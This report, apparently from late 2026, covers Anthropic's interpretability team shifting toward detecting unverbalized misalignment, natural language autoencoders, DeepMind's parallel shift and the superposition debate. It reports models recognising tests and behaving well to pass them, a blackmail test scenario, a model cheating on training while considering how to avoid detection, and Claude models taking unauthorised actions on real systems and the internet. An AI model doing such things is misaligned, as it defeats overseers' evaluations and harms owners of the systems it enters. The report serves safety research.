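In March 2025 the interpretability team was still trying to explain neural networks completely, by splitting a model into understandable parts and working out how those parts produce its behaviour. The team no longer puts that goal first. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that over the past year the team had moved toward research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

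The team now concentrates on catching misaligned behaviour (behaviour a model's developers don't want) that the model doesn't put into words, and on finding its causes. It still does basic science on how models think and how they generalise from their training. One result is a July 2026 paper on what Anthropic calls a "mental workspace" in Claude, which holds thoughts that don't appear in the model's output.

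This is a change from the research manager advertisement that was online in January 2026, in which Anthropic called a mechanistic understanding "the most robust way to make advanced systems safe". But Anthropic has continued to work on the older methods. It published a research note in May 2026 on predicting which features will steer a model's behaviour, and another in June on a new kind of sparse autoencoder.

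### Why the team changed course

Developers usually monitor a model by reading what it writes, including the reasoning it writes out before answering, called its chain of thought. Lindsey worries that this will catch fewer problems as models improve. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its newest models, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, a monitor has to inspect their activations, the numbers that make up their internal activity.

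Models had also started to cause trouble. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks on real people and cases in which a model tried to hide a forbidden action. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation led it to act. Anthropic also wants to predict how its training will affect the alignment of future models.

Fully understanding models became a lower priority because of research results. Lindsey acknowledges that completely explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors built on such translation tools, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

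### Turning activations into text

One of these tools is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Where a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's activity from a list of features, the new method uses a written description:

1. Record an activation from a language model such as Claude while it processes some text.
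2. Give the activation to a second copy of the model, the verbalizer, which writes an explanation of it in ordinary words.
3. Give only the explanation to a third copy, the reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the original activation.
4. Compare the two activations, and train the verbalizer and the reconstructor together so that the match improves.

A good match means the explanation contains information the reconstructor can use, but the explanation may still be false. The training also doesn't explicitly reward text that people can understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found that the explanations became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tried. The text probably stays readable because both trained copies start out as ordinary language models.

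The method makes some earlier findings much easier to get. In 2025 the team needed attribution graphs and a series of interventions to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned to rhyme with "rabbit". In Anthropic's 2026 research summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the planned rhyme appears in the method's explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activity on a similar couplet.

Anthropic has used the method to find out whether Claude can tell when it is being tested. In one simulation, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds compromising information about the engineer. In some runs, Claude did not blackmail the engineer or mention a test, but the explanations of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

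In a test of whether Claude does damage while writing code, for instance by deleting important files, the explanations showed signs of such suspicion 16% of the time, though Claude never expressed any. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and below 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

The low figure for real conversations matters most, because a tool that made up suspicion at random would make it up there too. But the verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it might work out that an activation came from an artificial-looking text even if the original model never drew that conclusion. Anthropic acknowledges that the explanations sometimes contain invented details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. Researchers can check these details against the text, but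 claims about a model's reasoning are much harder to check, so researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them with other methods.

Researchers got firmer evidence from an experiment with a known answer. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An AI auditor then had to find the motivation without access to the training data that had caused it. With natural language autoencoders, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without them, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Anthropic calls the setup a toy model of misalignment.

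The method also takes a lot of compute, since it generates hundreds of tokens to explain a single activation. In May 2026 Anthropic considered it impractical for reading every token of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring during training.

### Audits, incidents and the Alignment team

In late November 2026, Anthropic's website listed Interpretability and six other research teams: Alignment, Economics, Engineering, Frontier Red Team, Science and Societal Impacts. Interpretability's recent work overlaps most with Alignment's. According to Anthropic's *Alignment*, the Alignment team develops methods and data for training Claude, tests whether models stay honest and harmless, and works on the persona Claude should have.

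The natural language autoencoder paper is an example of the overlap. Five of its 20 authors (Ameisen, Batson, Lindsey, Adam Pearce and Sam Zimmerman) had also co-written the March 2025 paper on Haiku. Two others, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, are known mainly for alignment research. Marks was the first author of an earlier study in which some researchers gave a model a hidden goal and others, who didn't know the goal, tried to find it. The autoencoder paper lists everyone's affiliation as "Anthropic", so it doesn't show who belonged to which team.

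Much of the joint work happens in alignment audits, in which Anthropic investigates a model's behaviour before releasing it. An influential case was the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Neel Nanda and seven colleagues recount in Google DeepMind's December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's existing tests found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases, but Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them.

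Lindsey's team derived a direction representing awareness of being tested by comparing the model's activity on a single pair of contrasting prompts. When the team subtracted this direction from the model's activity, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues point out that in such experiments, researchers have to check that the model is behaving differently because it no longer suspects a test, and not because the intervention has disturbed it in some other way.

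Later audits used natural language autoencoders. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the autoencoders' explanations helped researchers find the training data responsible. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the explanations suggested that the model was thinking about how to avoid detection.

The team has also helped investigate incidents. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were being tested without cyber safeguards, and a configuration mistake in another organisation's test environment had given them internet access. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given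 the model internet access for these tests.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published before the full analysis was finished, Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning concerns how a model reached its decision, so evidence from inside the model is especially useful for diagnosing it. Lindsey counts the assessments of both the July and August incidents among his team's significant recent investments. Anthropic features the July assessment on the Alignment team's page, so some of Interpretability's work now appears under another team's heading.

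### Google DeepMind's similar change

Nanda, who left Anthropic in 2022, leads DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. He and his colleagues announced on 1 December 2025, a year before Lindsey's update, that the team had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It would instead work on problems that stand in the way of artificial general intelligence going well.

Google DeepMind's researchers had partly the same reasons as Lindsey: newer models behave in ways worth studying for safety, such as scheming or cheating on tasks. But they were more openly disappointed with what the field had achieved, especially with sparse autoencoders. They had spent much of 2024 making autoencoders reconstruct a model's activity more accurately, without knowing how accurate one had to be to be useful. Nanda said in a talk that he hadn't learned much in the first half of that year.

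Researchers had expected classifiers that used sparse features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false when they tested it on specific tasks. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, sparse autoencoders didn't beat the direction from a single pair of prompts. The DeepMind researchers still consider sparse autoencoders good for finding things nobody was looking for, such as a model's hidden goal or its planning ahead.

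DeepMind's policy is stricter than Anthropic's. Its researchers want every project to show results on a "proxy task", a measurable problem whose solution would count as progress toward the real goal, and to try the simplest methods first. Even a project that starts from curiosity should find such a task before long. Lindsey's team keeps basic science among its priorities. Neither group has ruled out the old ambition. Nanda and colleagues call it one bet among several and accept that it might work with more time and investment.

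Some safety researchers think abandoning such ambitions is a mistake. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one person feared that the next generation would give up on scientific breakthroughs before understanding what it had given up. Another replied that some people really believe smaller steps can substantially reduce the risk.

There is no sign that either company copied the other. But DeepMind's main example came from Anthropic, so Lindsey's team had at least some influence on Nanda's.

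### Who leads the team

Lindsey is the team's most visible leader at the end of 2026. He may have taken over Olah's role, or he may share the leadership with him. Nanda and colleagues wrote of "Jack Lindsey's team" in December 2025, which could refer to all of Interpretability or to a smaller group within it. The job advertisement online a month later still listed Olah as the research lead. Lindsey wrote the December 2026 update on behalf of the whole team, but didn't give himself a title.

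Olah was still taking part in Anthropic's discussions of alignment in late 2025. That November, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) thanked him, Lindsey and Batson for their help with *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay that began as an internal company document. Anthropic did not name the interpretability team's manager in the advertisement, but it wrote that the team had no open management positions, so somebody presumably held the job.

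The table lists each person's last appearance in the papers, advertisements and updates discussed so far.

| Person | Last appearance | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Olah | Research lead, in the advertisement online in January 2026 | Whether he still holds the role |
| Jack Lindsey | Wrote the priorities update, December 2026 | His title |
| Joshua Batson | Among the last five authors of the natural language autoencoder paper, May 2026 | Whether he leads a group |
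| Emmanuel Ameisen | Author of the same paper | His current role |
| Adly Templeton | Author of the paper on Haiku, March 2025 | Role since then |
| Trenton Bricken | Author of the paper on Haiku, March 2025 | Role since then |
| Tom Henighan | Author of the paper on Haiku, March 2025 | Role since then |
| Nelson Elhage | First author of two papers in 2022 | Whether Elhage changed teams or left |
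| Catherine Olsson | Led the induction heads paper, March 2022 | Whether Olsson changed teams or left |

Batson also edited a September 2025 research note by Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee, which Anthropic published in its *Circuits Updates*. Templeton, Bricken and Henighan are not listed on the May 2026 paper, but they may just have been working on something else. Elhage and Olsson have been missing from the team's main author lists for much longer, so they probably stopped working mainly on interpretability, but the lists don't show whether they left the company.

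Callum McDougall's apparent move to DeepMind is better supported. He co-wrote the March 2025 paper on Haiku and, by December 2025, had co-written the DeepMind team's post. People have joined too. None of the three equal first authors of the natural language autoencoder paper (Kit Fraser-Taliente, Subhash Kantamneni and Euan Ong) was on the March 2025 paper's author list.

### The dispute over superposition

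The team took up sparse autoencoders because it believed in superposition, which would mean that researchers would have to separate a network's features before they could study anything else. In 2026, Nick Cammarata, one of the people who first described superposition, argued that he and the others had misread the evidence. Cammarata, a former colleague of Olah's at OpenAI, now works at Goodfire, which also does interpretability research.

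In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata revisits the car feature that seemed to spread across dog neurons in InceptionV1. Cammarata and Olah found that circuit in 2019 and concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now believes that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

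Cammarata blames the confusing neurons in InceptionV1 on its architecture and on weak research tools. In the original network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture, but not to the size or training data, 99% to 100% were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. If superposition were the main explanation, the small networks should have combined unrelated things in single neurons.

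In this view, many neurons that seem to have several meanings started with one and grew to include related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) had one main job and about 7% had two related ones. The numbers depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity a researcher includes.

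Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on a newer Qwen model. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Another model could use a neuron's description to distinguish random text from passages that made the neuron fire, with 95% accuracy.

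Some of the support came from Anthropic. Jasmine Shone, a participant in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports researchers' projects, wrote a two-part study with Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. For example, one neuron in an open Llama model fires for two unrelated questions, one about a password cracker and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases, it makes "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. The researchers found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

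They used the Jacobian lens, a tool from the Interpretability team's July 2026 paper, to read the neurons' outputs. The lens shows which concepts a model represents in its middle layers. The team is still improving it, and in October Anthropic published a more reliable version by Kola Ayonrinde, who was also in the Fellows Program, and Lindsey.

Neurons gave more mixed results in practical uses. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

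There is still a good case for the team's earlier approach. Models store information in the residual stream as well as in neurons. The 2024 features came from the residual stream, and natural language autoencoders read it too. A large model has many more neurons than its residual stream has dimensions, so even if every neuron had one clear function, their outputs would have to overlap there, and researchers would still need a way to separate them.

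Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and their best results concern strong activations. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues used toy networks to prove that superposition can happen, but those networks don't show how much of it there is in Claude.

Many of the team's experimental results hold regardless of who is right about why neurons look the way they do. For example, swapping Texas features for California ones changed Haiku's answer. Cammarata's argument has more bearing on the resources the research needs. If neurons are as clear as the new studies suggest, researchers could have found many of the same concepts without training a second network with millions of features.
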